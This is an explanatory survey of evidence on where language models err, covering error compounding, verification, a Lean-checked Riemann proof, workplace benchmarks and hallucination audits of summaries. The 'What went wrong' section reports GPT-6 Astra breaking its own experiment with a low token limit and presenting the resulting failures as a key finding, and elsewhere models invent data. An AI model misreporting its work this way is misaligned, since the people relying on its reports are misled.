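Simple compounding, which assumes a constant, independent chance of error at each step, also fits poorly on repetitive tasks, where it seems most suitable. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) used about 200,000 prompts to test three reasoning models from 2025 on eight such tasks, including reversing a list, adding binary numbers and multiplying. They told the models not to use code, and concluded that simple compounding did not fit the results.

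One theory is that errors in exact work come from attention, the part of the network that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. The network uses the same attention parameters at every step, so if they are slightly wrong for a digit near the start, they stay wrong for the whole answer. As a result, errors at different steps tend to occur together.

Raju and Netrapalli therefore ignore individual steps and consider only the largest internal error during the whole answer, which they measure against an imaginary model that does the task perfectly. The answer is wrong if this error exceeds a threshold. The error can point in *q* directions, roughly the number of wrong tokens that are plausible at each step. Its size in each direction follows a normal distribution, whose standard deviation grows in proportion to the task's length *c*. These assumptions give an accuracy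 of

*a* = *γ*(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The incomplete gamma function, *γ*(*x*, *y*), is the part of the integral defining Γ(*x*) that runs from 0 to *y*, and is unrelated to the exponent *γ* above. The parameter *r* measures noise, and *rc*² is the average squared error divided by the squared threshold.

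With *q* = 2, the formula becomes much simpler:

*a* = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)).

The table compares this formula at *r* = 0.0001 to simple compounding with an error rate of 0.46% per step, chosen so that the two agree at length 100.

| Length | Raju and Netrapalli's formula | Simple compounding |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Over 99.9% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |

Under this formula, a model can do nearly every 50-item job perfectly and then fail most 200-item ones, so trying it on short jobs gives you little warning about long ones. Simple compounding would give you that warning by producing a few failures on the short jobs.

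Accuracy falls to around 60% at a length of 1/√*r*. Based on the fitted values, this length is about 140 items when Gemini 2.5 Pro reverses a list, but only 11 digits when it multiplies a number by 7,869. For the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, it is about seven digits on the same multiplication. Raju and Netrapalli then had Flash turn the numbers into polynomials, which label each digit with its place. This should make it easier for the network to attend to the right digits, and it raised Flash's length to about 16 digits, more than Pro managed without the labels.

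The evidence supports the curve better than the explanation behind it. The curve fits the data equally well if the error's variance grows in proportion to length instead of length squared, and Raju and Netrapalli chose the square mainly because it makes the values of *q* easier to interpret. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model switches methods depending on how long the numbers are, and when they told it which method to use, the formula fit again. Whether anything similar holds for ordinary office work is an open question.

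### Long chains that succeed

Language models can sometimes complete very long exact tasks, which suggests that sequential dependence isn't the main obstacle. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b work through MD5, a procedure that turns a text into a 128-bit fingerprint. Tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to copy four large numbers correctly through 196 tool calls. At 99% accuracy per step, simple compounding would give a 14% success rate. Of the 34 runs that produced an answer, 21 (62%) were right.

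That comparison makes the model look better than it is, because it leaves out 71 runs that never produced an answer. If they all count as failures, the success rate is 20%, which is what compounding gives at 99.2% reliability per step. Some of the 71 were development runs that stopped early, so a fair rate is probably between 20% and the rate without them. Runs that produce no answer are at least easy to notice. Pai and Xian also found that success collapsed when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from the text the model was continuing.

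*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) went much further, using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes just over a million moves, and the system made every one correctly. It gave each move to a separate agent, discarded suspicious replies and kept asking until one answer had enough more votes than the others. Even a simple majority of three independent votes, each right 99% of the time, is right 99.97% of the time, which raises the success rate over 50 steps from 60% to 98.5%.

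Votes for the same step often aren't independent, though. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long algorithmic puzzles, found that if a model is consistently wrong at even one step, the wrong answer wins the vote and the task fails, however good the model is at the other steps.

A model can also fail at a task without a chain of steps, as it did when Evans needed one number from one table. Sequential dependence explains why errors do more damage in some tasks than in others, but to explain where the errors come from, we need to look at how models learn.

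### The training data are mostly text

In the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in vast amounts of text, mainly from the internet, so it would be natural for it to get good at language first. Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, distinguish formal linguistic competence (knowledge of a language's rules and patterns) from functional linguistic competence (the ability to understand and use language in the world). *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) counts word forms, grammar and the meanings of words as formal. Functional competence can require abilities that have nothing to do with language. For example, you need formal competence to write a grammatical sentence about a refund, and functional competence to work out whether the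 customer is owed one.

Mahowald and colleagues based the distinction between formal and functional competence on neuroscience findings that the two depend on different mechanisms in the brain. They judged the models of early 2023 surprisingly good at formal competence but patchy at functional competence. Today's models are far stronger, so that verdict is out of date, but the distinction still helps explain why fluent prose is weak evidence of correct content.

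McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) make a more precise prediction in *Embers of Autoregression*. If a model's abilities all grew out of predicting text, it should do better when the right answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They asked GPT-4 to write lists of words in reverse order. It was right 97% of the time when the reversed list made a likely sentence and 53% when it didn't. For decoding a simple cipher, the figures were 51% and 13%.

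How common a task is also affects accuracy. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. In another example, GPT-4 decoded a message as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." The wrong sentence reads well, so someone without the coded message would have no reason to doubt it.

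This explanation fits open-ended text well. The shop wants an ordinary apology, and the training data contains many of them. A ledger contains payments and reference numbers that can't be predicted from other text, so a model that tends to produce familiar text will get some of them wrong.

Reasoning has weakened the effect but not removed it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It handled unusual versions of tasks much better than earlier models had. It made acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely ones, and it tended to reason for longer when the answer was improbable.

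*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found a similar weakness. Models did markedly worse on counterintuitive probability problems than on standard exercises, although many of the counterintuitive ones need only elementary rules. The counterintuitive problems are often worded like familiar ones that have different answers. Models that reasoned before answering were generally more robust, but a wrong suggestion in the question still made strong models less accurate.

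Training also explains why a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting it doesn't know. Some facts appear so rarely in the training data that the model has little to learn from. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from the first stage of training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training should correct this, but most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a model that is only 10% sure then scores higher on average by guessing, so developers who train models to do well on such tests are training them to guess. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the model's average score only when it was more than 75% sure.

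The strongest evidence against this explanation is that models now handle improbable text well. The numbers in MD5 look random, so training on more text doesn't make one more likely than another, yet gpt-oss-120b copied them through 196 calls in its successful runs. Code is also abundant on the internet, and models process it as text. The proportion of prose in the training data is therefore a poor predictor of whether prose tasks will go better than exact ones, and models edit Python files more faithfully than prose documents.

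### A reader can check prose quickly

The remaining explanation is that models may make as many mistakes in open-ended text as in exact work, but people find and fix them so easily that they hardly matter. Evans thinks this is why software development and marketing were the first fields in which generative AI was clearly useful. You can test a program, and you can read an advertisement for your own product and see what's wrong with it. If he is right, the tasks worth handing over are those you can check quickly, whether or not they have many acceptable outputs.

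Open-ended text is often quick to check, but a task can have one of these properties without the other. Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, gives sudoku as an example of a puzzle that takes much longer to solve than to check, yet a sudoku is an exact task with one right solution. The manager's summary is open-ended but slow to check properly.

People may also overestimate how well they check prose. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues this using consumer goods. If you thoroughly research something you own, you will usually discover a flaw that you would gladly have paid to avoid. You missed it when you bought the item because you didn't know what to look for, and manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. The "usually" is the writer's impression, not a measurement, but the same mechanism could plausibly affect language models.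 Developers train them partly on people's ratings, and that training won't remove a flaw that the raters can't see.

A reader can judge a draft's style in a minute and still know little about its accuracy. People are happy with drafts because they can check them quickly, but for many drafts a quick check isn't enough to justify that satisfaction.

### Mathematics

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below any given size can stray from its expected value. The result is surprising because a long proof ought to be one of the worst tasks for a language model, since later steps depend on earlier ones and one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof.

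The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has no paper to read. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, it consists of about 17 million lines of code, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The code is in Lean, a language for writing proofs so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every inference. The next day, the groups that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library confirmed that the code proves the hypothesis and announced "full confidence" in it, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

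Three of the explanations fit this case poorly. A theorem has many possible proofs, but they are a tiny fraction of the texts that look like proofs. If sequential dependence simply compounded errors, an even chance of getting 17 million lines right would require an error rate of about one line in 25 million. The training data can't have contained the proof, although they probably supplied much of what went into it. One number theorist told *Quanta Magazine* that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

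Checking explains the success much better, provided a program can do it instead of a reader. Lean rejects an invalid step and lets the model try again, so Claude didn't have to write 17 million lines without a mistake. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. Checking only the finished proof takes 194 complete attempts on average, or 9,700 steps, while checking each step before going on takes about 56 steps. For a proof of *n* steps, each with probability *p* of being right, checking as you go reduces the expected number of steps from *n*/*pⁿ* to *n*/*p*, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the proof instead of exponentially. Real proofs are harder than this, because a step can be valid without helping to finish the proof.

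Proofs in ordinary language have no such check. People announce proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year, and almost all are wrong, as Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. On the same day that Alpöge released his code, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof written by a person, Alessandro Masullo. Torres reports that readers using AI models were pointing out problems in it within hours. Models can evidently help find errors in prose too, but finding none in 940 pages would not have settled the matter the way Lean did.

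Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis for months. By his account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The finished proof is reliable, but that doesn't mean Claude could have produced it alone, and we can infer little from it about how often Claude's individual attempts were reliable.

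### Is automatic checking what matters?

Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training is easiest when everyone agrees which answers are right and each check takes seconds and can be run on many answers at once. It also helps if the checks measure quality accurately and can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. Code with good tests and proofs in Lean have most of these properties. Wei's argument fits the progress of the past two years far better than the idea that language models are good at language and bad at everything else.

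But a task that is easy to check in training may not be easy to check at work. *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that come with their own check, such as a program with tests, from problems that a developer can mark with an answer key, such as those in mathematics competitions. Both are good for training, but at work a check is useful only if it doesn't need the answer in advance. Researchers can mark refunds and changed bookings automatically because they know what the result should be. Although such tasks can be marked this way, Claude Opus 5 failed a third of Li's attempts at them, and a business using the agent has no answer key to catch the failures.

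A task also doesn't need an automatic check to be worth giving to a model. No program checks whether a reply to a complaint is tactful, and models rarely misspell a word even though nothing checks their spelling as they write. Models can do well at open-ended text because many errors in it do little harm, and at mathematics because a checker removes errors before they do any. Exact work without a good automatic check is therefore the most doubtful thing to give a model. A lot of office work is like this, including finding the number of elevator operators in 1980.

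Even a perfect check covers only what someone has stated precisely. Eight days before the Riemann proof appeared, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any proof of this kind. Three are technical: whether the code compiles, whether it proves the stated theorem, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel. The other is whether the theorem stated in Lean matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. A person has to answer that one, but it concerns a short statement rather than 17 million lines.

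The bookkeeper could divide up her work in the same way. A short program can confirm that every line on the bank statement matches exactly one ledger entry and that the amounts agree. If two customers called Smith each owe $40, it can't determine which one has paid. She would still have to check cases like that herself, but there might be only ten among the 200 entries, and the program could list them for her.

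## Expert ratings of finished work

No program can decide whether a reply to a complaint is good enough to send, so researchers ask people who have done such work for a living to judge it. Mertens and colleagues asked whether a manager would accept a model's output without changes. Patwardhan and colleagues used a harder test, in which experts chose between a model's work and a professional's. The hardest of the three tests was Epoch AI's, which graded models by the standard it applies to its own staff.

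### Would a manager accept it?

Mertens and colleagues took their tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. This removed purely physical work but kept many tasks that are only partly text. They collected one or two examples for 6,648 of these tasks and dropped any that the raters thought unrealistic. Five models from a pool of 41, all released by the third quarter of 2025, answered each of the 12,078 examples. People with experience of the job then rated the answers from 1 to 9, according to how a hypothetical manager would see them, and estimated how long the task takes a person.

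| Score | Meaning | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Needs editing (4 to 6) or substantial rework (1 to 3) | 40.0% |
| 7 | Usable without edits, meets the minimum | 10.3% |
| 8 | Usable without edits, as good as an average worker's | 22.7% |
| 9 | Usable without edits, better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

The last three rows add up to 60%, the share of answers that were usable without edits. Of all answers, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, so only about 10% were usable but below that standard. Raters called more of the usable answers superior than merely sufficient.

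A 60% acceptance rate is well above the break-even rate for the shop's complaint (20%) but far below the break-even rate for the bookkeeper's ledger (91%). An answer that scored 5 needs only some editing, so a user could save time even at a somewhat lower acceptance rate.

The 60% is an average over all 41 models, including small ones. The best models improved by 8 to 10 percentage points a year during the study, enough to halve their failure rate every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that pace has continued, the best models of December 2026 should succeed on a little under 80% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% on most of their tasks by 2030. They consider this a fast scenario because developers may not be able to keep increasing their computing power at the same rate.

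### Legal work at the bottom, maintenance at the top

Success varied by occupation, but less than one might expect. The table shows nine of the 22 job families. A more negative slope means success falls faster as tasks get longer.

| Job family | Usable without edits | Average task length | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | No clear slope |
| Life, physical and social science | 54.8% | 16.3 hours | −0.24 |
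| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | −0.29 |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours | −0.18 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | −0.28 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 57.4% | 14.1 hours | −0.18 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | −0.14 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 hours | No clear slope |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | No clear slope |

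Maintenance ranks highest because the sample includes only the parts of the job that a language model could plausibly help with, which excludes physical work such as repairing a boiler.

The low figure for legal work fits the idea that lawyers need exact wording, but the evidence is weak because the figure rests on 600 ratings out of more than 60,000. Lawyers also rated the legal answers, while maintenance workers rated the maintenance answers, so the gap between those two fields might reflect stricter raters as much as worse answers. Arts and media work, where many outputs are acceptable, scored only two points higher than computing and mathematics. If the number of acceptable outputs were all that mattered, the difference should have been much larger. However, the models answered the computing tasks in text for a person to read, and a program can look right but fail to run.

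### How success falls with length

The slope for all tasks together was −0.27, compared with −1.08 for METR's software and research tasks. Two hypothetical models that both succeed on 60% of three-hour tasks can illustrate what this difference means for short and long jobs.

| Time the task takes a person | Success with slope −0.27 | Success with slope −1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 70% | 89% |
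| 3 hours | 60% | 60% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 31% |

The middle column nearly matches the curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all their ratings. The curve is flat, so success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, but there is also hardly any length at which the model becomes dependable. Even for the best models in the study, the fitted curve reached 80% success only on tasks of about five minutes or less. Splitting a job into smaller pieces can make failure much rarer on METR's kind of task, but it helps less with ordinary text work. If a user cut a three-hour text job into five-minute pieces, each piece would be only about ten percentage points more likely to succeed than the whole job, and all the pieces would have to be good.

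A flat curve also makes a popular measure of progress misleading, namely the length of task that models complete at a given success rate. Mertens and colleagues calculate that this length doubled every 2.7 months. But with a slope of −0.27, a model with a 60% success rate has to gain only about two percentage points to double the length, compared with about eight with METR's slope. Mertens and colleagues point out this problem and prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

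Larger models were better mainly at short tasks. Those with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) had a slope of −0.32, compared with −0.23 for smaller ones. Newer models were better by about the same amount at every length. On this evidence, moving to a newer model helps more with long tasks than moving to a larger one of the same age.

### Is the difference in slopes real?

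The gap between −0.27 and −1.08 is the best evidence so far that length hurts open-ended work less than exact work. Mertens and colleagues consider several other possible explanations for the gap.

When Mertens and colleagues left the shortest tasks out of METR's data, the curve became only slightly less steep, with its slope moving from −1.08 to −0.99. METR's tasks start at a few seconds, while O\*NET contains nothing as trivial as typing a single command, so near-certain success on trivial tasks might have made METR's curve look steeper than it is for real work.

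Poor estimates of task length could have flattened the paper's own curve. If raters often misjudge length, they count some short tasks as long and some long tasks as short, which blurs any difference between the two. But to flatten a slope of −1.08 to −0.27, the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, so that a one-hour task was recorded as taking 11 minutes or five and a half hours. Errors that large seem unlikely, though smaller ones may have flattened the curve somewhat.

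Averaging over many models and occupations might also hide steep curves, so Mertens and colleagues fitted the curve to each model separately. They found none nearly as steep as METR's. Among job families, personal care and service had the steepest slope, at −0.39, and in half of the families task length made no statistically detectable difference. When they controlled for the rater, occupation and model, the slopes were between −0.17 and −0.25, flatter than without those controls.

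The remaining explanation is the nature of the tasks. METR's tasks include finding a subtle bug or implementing a known algorithm, while O\*NET's often have no single right answer. Mertens and colleagues call this difference potentially more important than the other explanations. Their caution is fair, because they reached this explanation by elimination and did not compare exact and open-ended versions of the same task. The slope for computing and mathematics, −0.29, is also almost the same as the slope for management, which counts somewhat against exactness as the explanation.

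The two studies also judged success differently, which may explain part of the gap. Most of METR's tasks have right or wrong answers, while Mertens's raters gave their opinion of each answer. Raters may accept a fluent answer without checking what it says. Suppose that true success fell from 80% on five-minute tasks to 30% on 40-hour ones, and that raters accepted half of the bad answers. The ratings would then fall only from 90% to 65%, and the slope, measured in log-odds, would be about 30% flatter. The effect would be larger if raters missed a greater share of bad answers on long tasks, which is plausible because there is more to get wrong. This would probably not explain the whole gap, but someone would have to check the answers for errors to find out how much remains.

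Mertens and colleagues told the models to write no more than 700 words, to spare the raters, and 84% of the answers stayed under 600. They argue that such a limit would hurt performance on long tasks most and so make the curve steeper. But it could also make the curve flatter, because an engineer who spends 20 hours on a job usually produces more than fits in 700 words, while the model had to produce only a page or two of that work. The requests also included all the necessary information, which removed some of the steps where a model could fail in a long job.

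The 60% is therefore a better guide to drafting a letter from facts you already have than to doing a week-long project. The shop owner knows what the customer ordered and what went wrong, and can put both in the request. A 200-word reply is also about as long as the answers the raters judged.

### A model's work beside a professional's

GDPval avoids some of these problems because its tasks come with real files and products. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied requests based on their own work, along with the finished product, such as a slide deck, spreadsheet or legal document. The models had to produce the same kind of file, sometimes after reading more than a dozen others. An average of five experts reviewed each of the 1,320 tasks before it entered the test.

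Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on each of the 220 tasks that OpenAI published. Three experts compared each result with the professional's version, without being told which was which, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested in 2025, produced work that was as good as the professional's or better 47.6% of the time.

The comparison was not perfectly blind, because experts could have guessed which files came from AI. OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. An expert who disliked or admired AI could then have marked those files down or up.

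Experts also disagreed with one another. They gave the same verdict on 71% of comparisons, while choosing at random between the two files would give 50% agreement. These disagreements largely average out over 1,980 comparisons, but they matter for a single document because one experienced colleague would often reject a draft that another would accept. Mertens and colleagues collected about as many ratings as there were answers, so most answers got only one rating.

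#### Looks and accuracy

Claude Opus 4.1 won overall and did particularly well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 was more accurate. It was better at following instructions and getting calculations right. Claude did better on PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations, and GPT-5 on plain text, though Patwardhan and colleagues warn that the tasks with plain-text answers come from different occupations. Someone who used the overall ranking to choose a model for a letter or a short summary would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

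The experts preferred the professional's work for reasons that varied in seriousness. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they hadn't fully followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently left out promised files, ignored the data they had been given or used the wrong format. GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated. A missing file is a minor annoyance because the user notices it immediately. An invented figure in a well-formatted table is much worse, and it is the failure a grader is most likely to overlook.

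Many of the formatting failures were easy to prevent. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 general instructions to check its work rigorously, turn its files into images and look at them, avoid unusual characters and be brief. Stray black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, disappeared completely. The share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The instructions alone raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points. Anyone who uses a model for the same kind of document every week could write such instructions once and reuse them.

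GPT-5's poorer results on shortened requests fit this too. A person who has worked in an office for a year knows where the data are and how to present them, but a model needs that information in the request.

### Results for 2026 models

When GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval, experts preferred the professional's version in fewer than one case in six. If ratings measured everything that matters about a piece of work, most people in these 44 occupations should have been handing most of their documents over to a model by then.

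In a February 2026 Epoch AI report, Florian Brand and Greg Burnham explain why that doesn't follow. They looked at tests meant to measure economic value and concluded that models will become more useful as they improve on these tests, but that the tasks are "too self-contained to indicate full automation". Someone has already decided what each task is, found the right files and described the result.

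Kan and colleagues instead criticize tests such as GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy. They argue that AI's effects are very uneven and that many tasks aren't worth the price of a top model. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks from fields including chip design, biology, finance, law and cybersecurity, and leaves out government and real estate. That makes sense for tracking the most capable models, but it is less useful to a shop or an accounts department, whose work is more like the tasks in GDPval.

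GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx in November 2026, even though it did badly at software engineering. The same month, it came far behind Claude Fable 5.2 in a test at Epoch AI. A user can therefore learn little from an overall ranking about which model will do better on her own work, and she will probably learn more by trying both on a few old jobs.

### Marked like an employee

Staff at Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, spend their days writing short reports, analysing data and making charts, the sort of work that language models ought to do well. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how their colleagues tested this in October by giving six models 11 tasks each in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and planning research projects. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much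 background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scored each result by the share of an employee's requirements that it met. Only a score of 100% would have meant that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Every result would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

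Hong repeated the exercise with newer models in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Again, no model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points within a month, so these findings may soon be out of date.

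A model can average 82% and still completely fail to meet the standard. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all ten about 14% of the time. To have an even chance of meeting all ten, it would have to meet each one 93% of the time. Mertens's raters, by contrast, could give a 7 to an answer with several weaknesses as long as a manager would accept it.

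The scores also don't measure how much work is left. Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't put the models 65% of the way to automating the task, because they may have met the easy ones. For instance, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments somebody could run.

#### What went wrong

Epoch asked GPT-6 Astra to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that in 22% of the runs the model being tested could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The mistake would have been easy to miss from the write-up alone, because catching it required checking the experiment's setup and knowing that a low token limit can cause empty answers.

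Anyone could see that Fable 5.1's design for a graphic had failed. It had plenty of examples of Epoch's style, but its chart held so much information that it communicated little. Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. In the November round, Hong found that models doing research tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and have trouble telling which findings were important. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model whether its draft is good enough is a poor substitute for reading the draft.

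#### Well-defined tasks went better

At Epoch, the models did better on clearly defined work like coding and data analysis than on open-ended work like designing an experiment. This seems to contradict the idea that language models are most useful for open-ended tasks, partly because "open-ended" has two meanings. Hong and colleagues call a task open-ended if it requires judgement and nobody has specified what the result should be. The word can also mean that a task has many acceptable outputs. Designing an experiment is open-ended only in the first sense, because most of the possible designs won't answer the question, and only someone who knows the subject can tell which will. A polite reply to a customer is open-ended in both senses, and almost any competent version will do.

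The example of the experiment limits what one can infer from Mertens's ratings. A writer can be free to choose every word of a text even when the decision behind it has very few good answers. A manager who asks for a one-page summary of a 20-page report usually cares more about whether it picks out the right three points than about how it words them. Epoch's models did badly at picking out the key findings.

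The results of Epoch's test will keep looking bleak because the test is designed to keep only tasks that models can't yet do. When Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time, Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making from the test. Meanwhile, Epoch has partly automated its chart-making, and its staff now use the model for it in their daily work.

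## Audits of factual errors in summaries, translations and drafted documents

A manager who accepts a one-page summary unchanged may never have compared it with the report. An auditor splits the summary into claims, which are statements that can each be true or false, and looks for each one in the report. "Sales fell 4% in March because two shops closed" makes at least three claims: sales fell by 4%, they fell in March, and the closures were the reason. If the report gives the closures only as a possible reason, the summary has distorted it. Other claims may contradict the report or appear nowhere in it.

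To find omissions, the auditor has to start with the source, list its facts and look for each one in the summary. Most will be missing because a summary is meant to be short, so she also has to decide which of the missing facts mattered.

### One error rate or another

Suppose that 1% of a model's claims are wrong, independently of one another, and that each summary contains 30 claims. The chance that a summary contains no errors is 0.99³⁰, or 74%, so 26% of summaries contain at least one. With 100 claims per summary, 63% would. An advertisement that counts claims could truthfully say that the model is right 99% of the time, even though a critic who counts summaries would find errors in about a quarter of the 30-claim ones.

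Errors may also cluster within summaries. A thousand of these summaries contain about 300 errors, which would affect about 260 summaries if the errors were independent, but no more than 100 if they always came in threes. A user who has to vouch for the whole page cares most about the share of summaries with an error, while the error rate per claim is a better guide to how much she will have to correct.

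Checking claims by hand is expensive. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), people looked for evidence on about 1,900 claims from chatbot answers, which cost around $7.50 per claim. Checking a 30-claim summary at that price would cost about $225, or less if the auditor already had the source. Two more people then labelled 50 of the paper's claims using the same evidence, and all three labels matched for 94% of those 50.

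Large audits use models as checkers, which make mistakes of their own. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested checkers on 29,320 human-labelled claims. Two commercial models accepted about 89% of the supported claims and caught about 67% of the unsupported ones. Given 1,000 claims, ten of them wrong, a checker like this would catch about seven of the ten but also flag 109 correct claims. The measured error rate would be nearly 12%, when the true rate was 1%. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a checker called VeriScore. Human annotators confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" labels.

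If the same checker reviews two writers and raises false alarms about both equally often, its comparison of them is more trustworthy than the error rate it finds for either one.

### Summaries of a supplied document

Vectara, which sells software that detects hallucinations (statements that a model has made up or that its source doesn't support), ranks models by how often their summaries contain them. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, and the published rate is the share of summaries that Vectara's detector flags. If every summary had 30 independent claims, a rate of 10% would mean that about one claim in 285 was hallucinated.

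When Vectara introduced this set of articles, which is harder than its old one, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro were all above 10%. Newer models have not clearly done better. According to Hobbs and Hinson, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2% on October 22, 2026, while GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%.

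Models have become much better at mathematics, so it would be odd if they had become worse at summarising an article. Part of the explanation may be Vectara's instructions, which forbid inference and outside knowledge. A model that adds true background information breaks this rule, and more capable models may be more inclined to add it. The detector could also be inaccurate. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which describes Vectara's own work, introduced a second leaderboard with a different checker because existing detectors have limitations.

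In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), Xia, Batorski and colleagues audited the summary features built into Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. They collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles in February and March 2026. GPT-5.5 compared each summary sentence with the article, and its labels matched human labels 94% of the time on a sample. The articles supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something that the article neither confirmed nor denied. Edge did best, with 88.3% of sentences supported, and Chrome did worst, with 76.6%.

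Most of the unsupported sentences were harmless, containing loose wording or background that was usually true. Xia and colleagues examined a sample by hand and found that only about 5% of the inaccuracies were inventions. The sampled summaries averaged about ten sentences. The table assumes that errors are independent and shows how much the definition of an error matters at that length.

| What counts as an error | Share of sentences | Share of ten-sentence summaries with at least one |
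|---|---|---|
| Anything the article doesn't fully support | 17.2% | 85% |
| A contradiction of the article | 2.5% | 22% |
| An invention | Under 1% | Under 10% |

#### Compared with summaries by people

A model's error rate means little without a human error rate to compare it with. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, using four automatic methods that split each summary into claims and check them. The table gives the approximate share of claims that the source did not support, averaged over the four methods.

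| Source | Human | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Very long documents in Chinese | 16% | 22% |
| Several documents at once | 18% | 25% |
| Video presentations | 20% | 27% |
| EU legal documents in 24 languages | 15% | 21% |
| Research papers, for a general audience | 31% | 26% |

These rates are far too high to be consistent with Vectara's. If a fifth of all claims were really wrong, almost every 30-claim summary would contain an error, and Vectara's detector would have to miss most of them. Much of that fifth is probably false alarms and harmless additions. But people did better than the models on four of the five kinds of source, by about six percentage points on each. The exception was research papers, where human writers often explain the science using facts that aren't in the paper. That disadvantage disappeared when the checkers could also consult the web.

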